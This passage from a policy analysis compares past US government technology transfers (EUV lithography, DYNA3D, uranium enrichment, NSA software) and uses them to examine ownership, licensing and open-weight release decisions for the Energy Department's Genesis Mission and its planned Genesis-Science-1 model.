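The critics were therefore right that a foreign company would dominate the business, but they had worried about a different company. Excluding ASML might not have saved the American manufacturers, which were already small and needed many years of investment before they could sell a machine. The United States also kept more influence than the critics expected. From 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government refused to let ASML ship EUV machines to China. A government would have much more trouble enforcing such a restriction on an AI model, which is a file, than on a bus-sized machine that needs constant servicing.

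### A bomb simulation that became a car-crash program

John Hallquist, an engineer at Livermore, wrote the first version of DYNA3D in 1976. The laboratory was designing a nuclear bomb that aircraft could drop from low altitude, and it needed to know whether the casing would survive hitting the ground. DYNA3D divides an object into thousands of small pieces and calculates how each one bends or breaks in tiny time steps. The government cancelled the bomb, but the program worked just as well for other collisions.

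In 1978 Livermore released the source code without restrictions after a request from France, apparently because it saw no reason to refuse. Congress passed the Stevenson-Wydler and Bayh-Dole acts two years later, so neither act can have caused the release. ESI, a French engineering company, based its own crash simulation program on the code, and carmakers began to replace some physical crash tests with calculations.

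Hallquist left to found Livermore Software Technology Corporation in 1987 and developed the code into the commercial product LS-DYNA. The engineering software company Ansys bought his company in 2019 for $775 million. Because the original code was in the public domain, the laboratory had no claim to any of that money.

Livermore withheld the details of the bomb and the separate programs that simulate a nuclear explosion. It later restricted DYNA3D as well, supplying newer versions only to partners who signed an agreement, but this could not affect the copies already in circulation.

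The release looks like a success, since it made cars safer and did no obvious harm to national security. But the laboratory could not have known how people would use the program ten years later. Early users needed a very expensive computer to run it, which limited their number. Cheaper computers later removed that barrier, and they will probably do the same for today's largest AI models.

### Selling the uranium enrichment business

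Uranium enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. The same technology can produce the low concentration needed for power stations and the high concentration needed for bombs. The federal government ran the American enrichment business until 1993, and by then it had lost much of the world market to European and Russian competitors.

Two statutes directly caused this transfer. The Energy Policy Act of 1992 created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company, and required it to operate profitably and maximise its long-term value to the Treasury. A second act in 1996 authorised its sale. In July 1998 the government sold 100 million shares at $14.25 each. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion, including money the company borrowed as part of the sale. Congress was trying to reduce the deficit at the time, which made the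 sale more attractive.

USEC had also taken over a process that Livermore had been developing since the 1970s and on which the government had spent well over $1 billion. The process used lasers to charge uranium-235 atoms in a vapour so that a charged plate could collect them. In June 1999, less than a year after privatisation, USEC stopped the work because the expected returns no longer justified the cost. USEC was entitled to do so as a private company, but the transfer that gave it this power was supposed to bring the technology into use.

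USEC's national security role caused a more serious argument. In 1993 the United States had agreed to buy reactor fuel that Russia would make over 20 years by diluting 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled warheads. USEC was the government's agent for these purchases. Each delivery replaced fuel that USEC could have made itself, often at a marginal cost below the price it paid Russia, so the company could earn more by importing less. National security required it to import as much as possible.

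Joseph Stiglitz, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers in the mid-1990s, opposed the privatisation for this reason. He later wrote that USEC had turned down a Russian offer of larger deliveries. Thomas Neff, the physicist who had first proposed the uranium purchase, also warned that privatisation put the deal at risk. In 1999 USEC asked for federal help with its losses on the Russian contract and considered resigning as the government's agent.

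The two sides agreed on new prices in 2002, and Russia made the last delivery in 2013. USEC filed for bankruptcy a few months later and now operates as Centrus. The critics were right about the conflict of interest, but the government had enough influence to keep the purchases going. It still owned the enrichment plants that USEC leased, and it had kept limits on foreign control and the classification of sensitive designs.

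A privatised AI project could face a similar conflict if the government expected it to earn money from its own model and also to do security work that helped its competitors, such as testing their models for dangerous abilities or sharing a defensive tool with them for free. The USEC case suggests giving such work to an organisation that does not profit from neglecting it.

### Software from the National Security Agency

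The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects American government systems, so it has reasons both to publish software and to keep it secret.

In December 2000 the NSA published Security-Enhanced Linux, a set of changes to the Linux operating system that limits what each program can do, even if an attacker takes control of that program. The agency wanted commercial systems to be more secure because the government depends on them, and it published the changes because a defence of this kind helps only if many people install it. The developers of Linux added the changes to their standard version in 2003, and Android phones later used them too.

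Ghidra, a tool from the NSA's more secretive work, turns a finished program back into something close to readable source code, so that an analyst can find out how the program works without the author's help. Such tools help defenders study viruses and attackers look for flaws. The public first learned of Ghidra in 2017, when WikiLeaks published CIA documents that mentioned it. The NSA released the program in March 2019 and the source code a month later, under a licence that allows commercial use. It hoped that outsiders would improve the tool and that future recruits would already know how to use it. Attackers gained little from the release because similar products were already on sale.

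Individual staff also took NSA technology into business. In 2011 the agency gave a database called Accumulo to the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that manages open-source projects. Some of Accumulo's developers then left the agency to found Sqrrl, a company that Amazon later bought. In 2012 a Senate defence bill proposed restricting the Pentagon's use of Accumulo because similar databases already existed outside government. The objection was about competition with the private sector, not security.

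The NSA kept its tools for breaking into computers secret, but secrecy did not protect them. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows and that security researchers widely attribute to the NSA. The following month criminals or state hackers used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked up computers around the world, including those of British hospitals. Microsoft had already issued a repair, but many organisations had not installed it. An agency that withholds a dangerous AI model would likewise need a plan in case somebody steals it.

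### Weapons codes that stayed inside

Livermore released DYNA3D but has never offered companies the programs it uses to design nuclear weapons. The laboratory and its operating contractor were the same in both cases, and the difference was mainly legal. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret from the moment somebody creates it until the government decides otherwise, so officials don't have to justify withholding it. The duty to transfer technology "where appropriate" does not override such a clear rule.

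All the pressures that moved EUV lithography out of the laboratories were missing for these programs. There was little demand for the programs because no legitimate company builds nuclear weapons, so none lobbied for a licence. The laboratories also did not need licence income to continue the work. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992 and has since relied on simulations to check its weapons, which gave Congress a reason to pay for better simulations.

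Even here, laboratories controlled copies less well than licences. In 1999 investigators found that a scientist at Los Alamos had copied weapons codes onto portable tapes. He said he had thrown the tapes away, but the FBI searched a landfill without finding them, and the laboratory could not establish where all the copies were. He pleaded guilty to one count of mishandling the information. Nobody proved that he had given it to anyone else, and the judge apologised for how the government had treated him.

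Secrecy also loses its value when outsiders make the same discovery. Between 1970 and 1974, three employees of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out how two people could communicate secretly without first exchanging a key. GCHQ told nobody outside government until 1997, but researchers at Stanford and MIT discovered and published the same ideas in 1976 and 1977. Online shopping and banking now depend on them. GCHQ's secrecy gained it a few years at most, and others received the credit and the commercial benefit. A state AI project that withheld a training method could expect a similar result if private companies were working on the same problem.

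### What changed at the laboratories after the 1980s

Until the late 1980s, the Energy Department often obstructed licensing. Schacht and McLoughlin summarise complaints to Congress that headquarters took up to two years to decide on patents and licences. Officials also cited national security when a technology was clearly for civilian use. The department changed its policy after Congress passed new laws and the Cold War ended. In 1991 the Energy Secretary formally committed the department to speeding up transfers.

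In *Privatizing R&D* (1999), the economists Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner tried to measure the effect using data on 23 laboratories that the department owned between 1977 and 1997. They compared the laboratories with universities on the number of patents per dollar of research and on how often later patents cited them, which is a rough measure of a patent's importance. They also studied two laboratories in detail.

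Jaffe and Lerner found that the laboratories had started with far fewer patents per research dollar than universities and had roughly caught up by the late 1990s. University patents received fewer citations on average as their number grew, but the laboratories' patents did not. *Reinventing public R&D* (2001), the published version of their study, concluded that the reforms had a substantial effect, contrary to the usual view that they had failed. Some of its yearly figures appear here in 1995 dollars.

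| Energy Department laboratories | 1987 | 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Total research spending | $5.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| Invention disclosures | 857 | 1,886 |
| Exclusive licences | 14 | 82 |
| Non-exclusive licences | 23 | 662 |
| Licence revenue | $0.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Active CRADAs | None | 1,677 |

Licensing grew quickly while research spending fell, but licensing revenue was still only about 13 cents for every $100 spent on research. The laboratories reported 1,627 inventions in 1963, not many fewer than in 1996, when they had a similar research budget. The reforms therefore seem to have changed what the laboratories did with their inventions more than how many they made.

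The growth also depended on political support. Livermore received $55 million for technology transfer from the department in 1994 and carried out almost 200 joint projects with industry during this period. Its officials came to think that so many unrelated projects distracted staff from the laboratory's main work. In 1995 a newly Republican Congress cut the funding, after some members called the programme corporate welfare. The number of active CRADAs across the laboratories fell from 1,677 to 749 in one year. The statutes had not changed, so the funding must have mattered more than the legal duty to transfer technology.

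The Idaho laboratory is the best test of what happens when an operator has a direct financial interest in licensing. Under a contract awarded in 1994, Lockheed gave up several million dollars in management fees in return for 20 percent of licence income, rising to 35 percent once income passed $2 million. Lockheed hired business executives to run the licensing office, and a partner in its consortium promised a $10 million venture fund. In fiscal year 1997, Idaho produced seven of the 19 new companies that came out of the department's laboratories.

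Lockheed made a poor bargain, receiving only about $130,000 by the end of that year. Some scientists who wanted to start companies also complained that the contract encouraged Lockheed to favour large corporations, which could pay more upfront. In 1998 the department decided to put the contract out to bid again. It rated Lockheed's licensing work highly but was unhappy about worker safety and a clean-up project that Lockheed had not carried out at the agreed price. The operator of a state AI project could conclude that licensing success will not save its contract if something goes wrong on safety.

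Jaffe and Lerner also found that laboratories did better commercially if they stayed focused on a few fields, were run by a university or had recently changed operators. They warn that 23 laboratories are too few for strong conclusions about such differences. The end of the Cold War also pushed weapons laboratories towards industry in the same years as the reforms, so the two effects are hard to separate. Patents and citations measure only use, so a harmful release would look like a success in this data if enough people built on it.

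Complaints from competitors sometimes led laboratories to license technology more widely. In 1998 a small Alabama company and Livermore both held patents on low-power radar, and the company's congressman asked three committees to investigate Livermore's licensing. According to Jaffe and Lerner, fear of such complaints led Livermore to advertise its technologies widely and encourage companies to accept non-exclusive licences. This made the process fairer, but it also gave more companies the technology.

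### The dispute over the 5 percent

Supporters of Bayh-Dole still say that the government had licensed fewer than 5 percent of its 28,000 patents. The Bayh-Dole Coalition's *Impact of the Bayh Dole Act and Academic Technology Transfer 2026* (2026) contrasts this figure with the licences and options that universities granted in 2025, which numbered more than 10,277. Palmer's *Commercialized Federal Research Has Generated Trillions, Study Finds* (2026) attributes the same 5 percent figure to GAO.

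The number is less well supported than its long use suggests. In *Bayh-Dole Patent Trends*, Abdulla and Corrigan (2023) trace it to the 1976 testimony of a Commerce Department official, who gave it as an estimate, and they report that the figures were difficult to corroborate.

Even if the figure is correct, it may not mean what supporters claim. In a 1996 article, *Public Research and Private Development*, the law professor Rebecca Eisenberg pointed out that many of the 28,000 patents came from Pentagon contractors who could have kept the rights to their inventions but chose not to. The companies best placed to use these patents had therefore already rejected them, and even an excellent licensing office would probably have licensed only a small share.

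The same objection applies to the 25 to 30 percent rate that supporters give for company-owned inventions. Those companies had kept the inventions they expected to use, so the gap between the two rates is poor evidence that company ownership made the difference.

Abdulla and Corrigan add that the number of academic patents had already roughly quadrupled in the 15 years before Bayh-Dole, so the act may have been partly a response to university patenting. None of this proves that government ownership worked well. Companies complained about confusing rules and slow decisions, and the Energy Department's record before 1989 supports them. But the figure for the 28,000 patents cannot show that an AI model would go unused if the government owned it. Companies rejected many of those patents because they saw no profit in them, and they are very unlikely to see a frontier model as unprofitable.

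### An estimate of up to $3.3 trillion

*Measuring the Impact of American Innovation*, published by the Bayh-Dole Coalition on 22 September 2026, estimates that university and non-profit inventions have added "as much as" $3.3 trillion to economic output and supported 7.6 million job-years (a job-year is one job for one year). The consultancy Vital Transformation did the analysis. The coalition exists to defend the Bayh-Dole Act, and its director, Joseph Allen, worked on the original bill as a Senate staff member, according to the report.

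The method comes from an earlier study for AUTM, the association of university licensing offices, and a biotechnology trade group. Pressman, Planting and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Contributions of University/Nonprofit Inventions in the United States*, began with the royalties that universities reported in AUTM's voluntary survey. They then had to estimate the sales behind those royalties, because the survey doesn't ask for them:

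$$\text{product sales} = \frac{\text{royalties on sales}}{\text{assumed royalty rate}}$$

Suppose universities received $20 million in such royalties. That would mean companies sold $1 billion worth of products if the average rate was 2 percent, but $400 million worth if it was 5 percent. After estimating sales, the model uses government data on how industries buy from each other to calculate the effect on suppliers and the wider economy.

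The estimates depend heavily on the assumed royalty rate. For 1996 to 2020, Pressman and colleagues calculated $1.9 trillion in output with a 2 percent rate and $631 billion with a 5 percent rate, both in 2012 dollars. The higher figure also assumed that companies made more of the products in the United States. The new figure of "as much as" $3.3 trillion is the top of a range. If the bottom is again about a third of the top, it would be roughly $1.1 trillion.

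The model also assumes that the new products did not replace others. If a university's drug took sales from an older drug, the model counts all of the new sales without subtracting the lost ones. More importantly, it does not estimate what would have happened under different ownership rules. Some of these inventions would have reached the market without Bayh-Dole, especially those that companies could have adopted straight from a published paper. The estimate is therefore better evidence that university inventions are valuable than that the act made them valuable.

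Other errors lead to undercounting. Pressman and colleagues point out that a product disappears from the data once its maker no longer has to report sales to the university. The *Technical Appendix* from NCSES, the federal agency that collects science statistics, says the AUTM survey misses some activity. For 2023, the survey counted 6,074 university patents, while patent office records showed 6,612.

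By Abdulla and Corrigan's count, which includes patents that agencies own, patents on government-funded inventions rose less than fivefold between 1981 and 2020. The coalition also claims that such patents have increased more than 70-fold since 1980, probably using a different definition. The smaller increase is safer to use, and it roughly matched the growth in American patents generally.

The $3.3 trillion excludes inventions made inside federal laboratories. NIST has published a preliminary model of the same type for those inventions, covering 2008 to 2015. Neither model would be much help for a state AI project, because both start from royalties. They would assign no value to an AI model that the project published for free, or to an accident it prevented by withholding one.

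### Why a general model is harder to divide

In all the releases above, the government could separate what it gave away from what it kept. Livermore published a program that simulates how metal bends but kept the nuclear physics, and the NSA published a tool for analyzing software but kept its methods of attack. The table shows how much work each recipient still had to do and how much control the government still had. The last row is an inference about the case where a project hands over a model's weights.

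| What left the government | What a user still needed | Control after release |
|---|---|---|
| EUV inventions and know-how | About 20 years of development and billions of dollars | Considerable, through export rules on the machines |
| DYNA3D source code | Engineers and, at first, a supercomputer | None over the public version |
| Enrichment business and laser process | Large plants, which the government leased out | Considerable, through ownership, licences and classification |
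| Ghidra | An ordinary computer and a skilled analyst | None |
| Weights of a frontier model | Powerful computers, but perhaps little expertise | Over a few licensees, if none of them leaks the file |

Patents are the least similar to a model, because a company that licenses a patent still has to build the product. The 1997 CRADA gave ASML a head start, but the company still needed two decades to make a reliable machine.

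Computer programs are a much closer match to AI models because people can copy both perfectly and at almost no cost. Once DYNA3D was public, a foreign company could build a rival product from it and the laboratory could not stop it. However, DYNA3D did one job, and its users had to be engineers. A general model can do thousands of jobs, including some that its developers haven't discovered, and it can supply part of the expertise that a user lacks.

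A model that is good at repairing software is usually also good at finding its flaws, and both abilities are in the same weights. This makes it much harder to release the useful ability while withholding the dangerous one. The weapons laboratories never had to solve this problem, because the nuclear physics was in a separate program.

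## The Genesis Mission as a working case

The federal government has no project to build AGI. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for speeding up research with AI, is the closest thing to one. It brings national laboratories and leading AI companies together under existing technology transfer law, and it plans to publish the weights of a large language model. Because it is a science programme, it is better evidence of how the department handles ownership and release than of how anyone would handle a dangerous model.

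### A programme for science

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with Executive Order 14363. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. It directs the Energy Secretary to build a computing platform and train models on federal scientific data. It also calls for agents, AI systems that carry out a series of tasks on their own, to test hypotheses and automate research. The platform would include separate models for different scientific fields. The order does not call for a system that matches people across all intellectual work.

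Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, complained in February that coverage of it focused too much on AI. He described the work as "AI for something — for science, for engineering" in FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year* (2026).

Later publicity describes the mission less carefully. *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE's Genesis Mission* (2026), an article about a prize for Gil, calls the mission's tools and research "superintelligence", a word that does not appear in the order. The work is still recognisably science, with 33 research challenges in areas such as fusion and biology and a first group of 297 teams from 369 institutions.

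### What the order requires

Section 5(c) tells the Energy Secretary to set up ways of working with companies and other outsiders, and gives CRADAs and shared use of laboratory facilities as examples. The Secretary must also produce:

- standard partnership agreements, including CRADAs and agreements on using data and sharing models
- clear policies on the ownership, licensing, trade-secret protection and commercialisation of intellectual property from the mission, including the results of experiments that AI directs
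- strict rules for outsiders' access to datasets, models and computers, covering classification, privacy and export controls
- procedures for vetting and authorising outside users

The order sets no deadline for any of these, although it gives the department 60 days to list its research challenges and 270 days to demonstrate the platform.

Partnerships must "preserve the security of Federal research assets and maximize public benefit", but the order doesn't rank the two aims, so an official could cite security to hold a model back and a company could cite public benefit to obtain it. Neither could sue under the order, which states that it creates no enforceable rights. A separate clause requires the platform to meet classification and cybersecurity standards. These protections apply to people who want to use the mission's own resources, but they don't control a published model.

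The ownership policy can do less than the order's wording suggests. LawAI, an AI law research group, points out that the order cannot itself provide new legal authority. The Secretary therefore cannot use the policy to take inventions from a university that has the right to elect title under Bayh-Dole. The Secretary can use it to direct how laboratories and contracting officers exercise powers the department already has, such as waiving its claim to a large company's inventions. The policy would matter most on questions the statutes don't address, above all the treatment of model weights.

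The law also requires an inventor to be human, so if an AI agent proposes a new battery material and a robotic laboratory makes and tests it, there may be no patent and therefore no subject invention for Bayh-Dole to cover. Whoever held the data and kept it secret would control the result in practice, unless an agreement provided otherwise.

Section 6 requires a yearly report to the President through his science adviser and the White House budget director. One of its six items covers public-private partnerships, including "any technology transitions or commercialization activities". No item covers models that the department withheld or security failures, and the yearly reports under the Stevenson-Wydler Act also omit both. The Secretary could still raise these subjects under the item on needs and recommendations, for example by requesting new legal authority to control withheld models.

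### What the department has published since

The first yearly report to the President was due by 24 November 2026. That month Gil's office publicised a progress report and a letter from him to researchers, according to the article on the Futurist Awards. The article doesn't identify either document as that report, and a search of news coverage found no separate one. The order doesn't require publication, so the department may have delivered its report on time.

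A brief search of public sources also found no intellectual property policy under section 5(c) and no standard agreement written for the mission. This is weak evidence that neither exists. The department had a model CRADA for its laboratories long before the order, and partners may be signing that instead.

The department has at least asked which rights in inventions and data the government, the laboratories and their partners should have to "best promote AI dominance". The question was part of a request for information about a consortium that would train AI models on laboratory data. *DOE asks for input on AI model development*, from STM, a trade association of academic publishers, describes the request and calls the plan separate from the Genesis Mission. But the plan's title, which refers to "transformational" AI models, closely matches that of ModCon, a department programme that now produces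 tools for the mission.

The law firm Carlton Fields warned businesses that joining the mission would probably limit their ownership of intellectual property, and that they would have to negotiate detailed terms on model sharing and liability. The firm inferred this from the order and did not cite any signed agreements. Until the department publishes a policy, each company has to negotiate to find out what terms it can get. That favours large companies with experienced lawyers and a product the department badly wants.

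### Genesis-Science-1

The mission's clearest example of technology transfer is Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific computing that the department and Arcee AI announced in July 2026. Arcee, a San Francisco start-up, trains open-weight models. *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's entire 2025 model range cost about $20 million to build and that investors now value Arcee at more than $1 billion.

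Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a language model with roughly a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Arcee is building it on the next generation of its Trinity models. The company wants it to help with the messy parts of research, such as repairing old code, recovering a simulation that stopped halfway and recording how it reached a result. In a press release, Arcee AI (2026) describes the division of work as follows.

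| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Obtaining the computing power | Arcee |
| Preparing the data and training the model | Arcee |
| Supplying laboratory data, code and run logs | The laboratories, after the department's release review |
| Defining research tasks and designing evaluations | Laboratory scientists |
| Conducting the evaluation and release | Arcee |
| Checking that the results are scientifically sound | Laboratory scientists |

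Universities, companies and non-profits can offer material through a website at Argonne National Laboratory. The Department of Energy oversees a five-stage review of these offers, including one stage on rights and handling (Department of Energy, 2026). Successful contributors keep ownership of their material, decide how others may use it and get early access to test the model.

These terms should attract contributors, but they could complicate commercial release later. Suppose a chemical company allows the project to use its data only for non-commercial research. Someone then has to decide whether a model trained partly on that data can go to commercial users, because one contributor's data can't easily be removed from the finished weights. The rights review is the best stage at which to reject such terms.

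Arcee promised to release the weights, a technical report and public demonstrations before the end of 2026. It does not seem to have released them by late November. The schedule was tight from the start, because contributors had until 14 September to deliver material for the later stages of training, which left three and a half months for that training, the evaluation and the release.

Neither Arcee nor the department named a licence in the announcements. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports that Arcee released an earlier model, Trinity-Large-Thinking, under Apache 2.0. This common open-source licence lets anyone use, alter and sell the work for any purpose, and includes a free patent licence from every contributor. If Arcee chose Apache 2.0 again, a laboratory that contributed code under it would find it much harder to sell an exclusive licence to a patented method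 that the code used.

The announcements also don't specify what kind of agreement Arcee signed. Arcee would probably own its new training methods under either a CRADA or an ordinary research contract, but only the research contract would give the department a march-in right over them.

### What companies give and receive

The department set up the Genesis Mission Consortium in February 2026 to bring companies and researchers into joint working groups. In October the White House announced that 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. Anthropic and Google also contributed. By late November the consortium had about 70 members, and industry had promised $2.5 billion to the mission as a whole (FedScoop,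 *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

The companies are mostly giving their own products. A company sets the price of its computing credits, so $1 million of credits may cost it much less than $1 million to provide. The two chipmakers, Nvidia and AMD, account for more than 60 percent of the $2.4 billion.

None of the reports gives terms for what the companies receive in return, but one visible commercial benefit is access to customers. In a July video demonstrating its platform, the department told researchers to pick a model and start working, with "No waiting on procurement", according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform*. Scientists who build their work around one company's model will probably want to keep using it after the free credits run out.

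Companies can also receive research money and use the platform themselves. Large teams needed a private-sector partner to apply for a share of $293 million. Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, laboratories and non-profits among the members of the first 278 winning teams. The winners get access to AI models and high-performance computing. Their awards are probably funding agreements, so the usual ownership rules would cover any inventions.

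Nvidia sells chips, so it also gains from open models. Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China* describes the company as one of the strongest supporters of open AI and one of the largest investors in open-weight start-ups. In July, Nvidia, the consortium's largest contributor, signed a letter asking policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

Uncertain federal funding could make contributors hard to refuse. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft for fiscal year 2027 would limit the department's Genesis-related spending to about $468 million. Industry has promised more than five times as much, but over an unstated period. Gil told FedScoop that funding limits what the mission can achieve, and he disputed reports that his office was diverting other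 research money to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

### Open work beside classified work

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, has a different role in the mission. *The Genesis Mission*, a trade press article (Jamison, 2026), reports that the agency will focus on classified AI development, data management and advanced models. Little else about this work is public.

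The department is therefore transferring its work with several degrees of openness. At the open end, it has published Genesis Agent Skills, a package of guidance and workflows for AI coding tools. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Releases Genesis Agent Skills for AI-Driven Research* (2026) reported in October that anyone can download it free. The table's entry for classified models is an inference from how classification normally works.

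| Part of the mission | Who can use it | Control over further spread |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Agent Skills | Anyone | None |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Anyone, once Arcee releases it | Practically none after release |
| Genesis Mission platform | Partner institutions with an authorised login | The department can vet users and withdraw access |
| NNSA's classified models | Staff with security clearance | Criminal penalties for disclosure |

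Open and classified work are less separate than the table suggests. According to a Department of Energy fact sheet, a team with experts from all 17 national laboratories, including the weapons laboratories, works across the department and NNSA on a shared library of models. The same people may therefore contribute to both open and classified projects, and they would take what they learn from one to the other.

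Sharing is safest when models move onto isolated networks and do not come back out. A weapons laboratory could copy Genesis-Science-1 onto such a network and train it further on secret data. Releasing the retrained model would be much harder, because reviewers cannot read its weights to see what secret information it contains.

Military work may also become a larger part of the mission. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in July that one new challenge was to speed up the design of weapons components. The Defense Department expected to commit more than $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion in fiscal year 2027. The 2027 amount is nearly three times the limit the Senate proposed for the Energy Department's own Genesis work.

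### Why the department chose open weights

Technology transfer law permitted the open release of Genesis-Science-1 but did not require it. The executive order called for policies on licensing and commercialisation, and the department could have complied by keeping the model closed and offering paid licences. The Stevenson-Wydler Act's duty to transfer technology applies "where appropriate", so the department could also have kept the model on its own platform.

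The Department of Energy (2026) gave scientific reasons for its planned open models, citing open science, reproducibility and lower barriers to advanced AI, and called the models a "shared public asset". Arcee, which admires the open models from Chinese laboratories, added that it wants American institutions to have a domestic alternative. Neither cited a legal duty. That omission proves little by itself, because agencies don't always mention the statutes behind a decision, but it is consistent with what the law allows.

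The choice of partner also made an open release very likely. Arcee's business is open-weight models, and a company that sold access to a closed model would have asked for different terms. An agency that wants to preserve its choices should therefore decide how openly it is willing to release a model before it chooses a developer.

Budget politics may also have encouraged the release. Gil has to persuade Congress to pay for what he calls a decade-long endeavour, and a model that every university can download is an easy result to show. In the 1990s, the amount of technology that left the department's laboratories depended more on funding than on the statutes, and the same could happen here.

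Mixing open and classified work probably reduces the pressure to release the more sensitive models. Universities and companies that get a free model, a platform and research money have less reason to campaign for access to NNSA's work. But the evidence is limited, because the mission is only a year old, no dispute over a withheld model has become public, and few companies would have wanted a weapons model anyway.

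A more serious weakness is that the department separates the work mainly by how secret the material is, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. Its release review checks the data and code that laboratories supply to Arcee. Each item could be harmless by itself, but a model trained on all of them could learn to combine them in a harmful way. The announcements describe tests of whether Genesis-Science-1 does useful and reliable research, but not tests for dangerous abilities, such as attacking a computer network or designing a pathogen. They also don't name an official who could stop the release. The department and Arcee may have unpublished plans for both.

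The published safeguards mostly concern the system around the model. Approved tools will run in isolated environments, and people will approve decisions that involve safety, security or publication. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* acknowledges that open weights don't remove the need for such controls and that each institution must enforce its own. A careful laboratory will do so, but someone who downloads the weights to cause harm can run the model without these controls.

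### If the model were at the frontier and dangerous

Genesis-Science-1 will probably be less capable than the best commercial models. The Decoder reports that Trinity-Large-Thinking scored 76.3 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 89.2. Arcee's chief executive, Mark McQuade, told Fortune that his goal was to catch up with Chinese open-weight models. If Genesis-Science-1 only reaches their level, publishing it should add little danger, because anyone can already download a similar model. The main uncertainty is what it will learn from laboratory material that other developers have never had.

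The department would face a much harder decision with a successor that matched the best commercial models. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has warned that people could misuse open models for cyber or biological attacks, according to Mint. Suppose testers found, a month before the planned release, that the successor could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus.

Arcee would hold the weights of Genesis-Science-1, because under the division of work it trains the model on computers that it obtained. The department could ask Arcee to stop the release, but its power to insist would depend on an unpublished agreement. Classification might not help, because outside the special rules for nuclear information, the government can classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The department could argue that Arcee produced the model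 for the government, since it built the model for the mission with the laboratories' help. Arcee could reply that it had paid for the computing and built a commercial product. The department would not want to settle that dispute in the last month before a release.

Arcee would also lose a lot if a release were stopped, because it has promised its investors and customers open models and a small company can't easily absorb the loss of its most important one. The department could reduce this conflict by agreeing in advance to compensate Arcee if it stopped a release for safety reasons. Otherwise Arcee would have to choose between its business and public safety while its own staff evaluated the model.

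OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have the opposite interest, since they would no longer face a free competitor. They also have some of the best experts on dangerous AI abilities, so the department would want their advice. It should get that advice from several companies and have government scientists repeat their tests.

The department could get most of the practical benefits it wants from open weights without publishing them. It wants laboratories to be able to run the model on their own computers, keep the same version for years, adapt it to a specialised field and avoid depending on an outside supplier. Laboratories need their own copies of the weights for that, but the weights don't have to be public. The department could negotiate copies for the national laboratories and let other approved researchers use the model through its platform. Small institutions and independent critics would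 lose the most, since they would need permission to study the model and might not get it.

Contributors to Genesis-Science-1 will be able to test the model before its release. If a model is dangerous, contributors should test it on servers that the project controls, because giving them the weights would amount to releasing the model before its evaluation was complete.

The department should also make its promises conditional. It invited contributions on the understanding that it would publish the weights, and contributors could fairly feel misled if it changed its mind. For a frontier model, the department should state in its first announcement which tests the model must pass before publication, who will judge the results and what contributors will receive if it fails.
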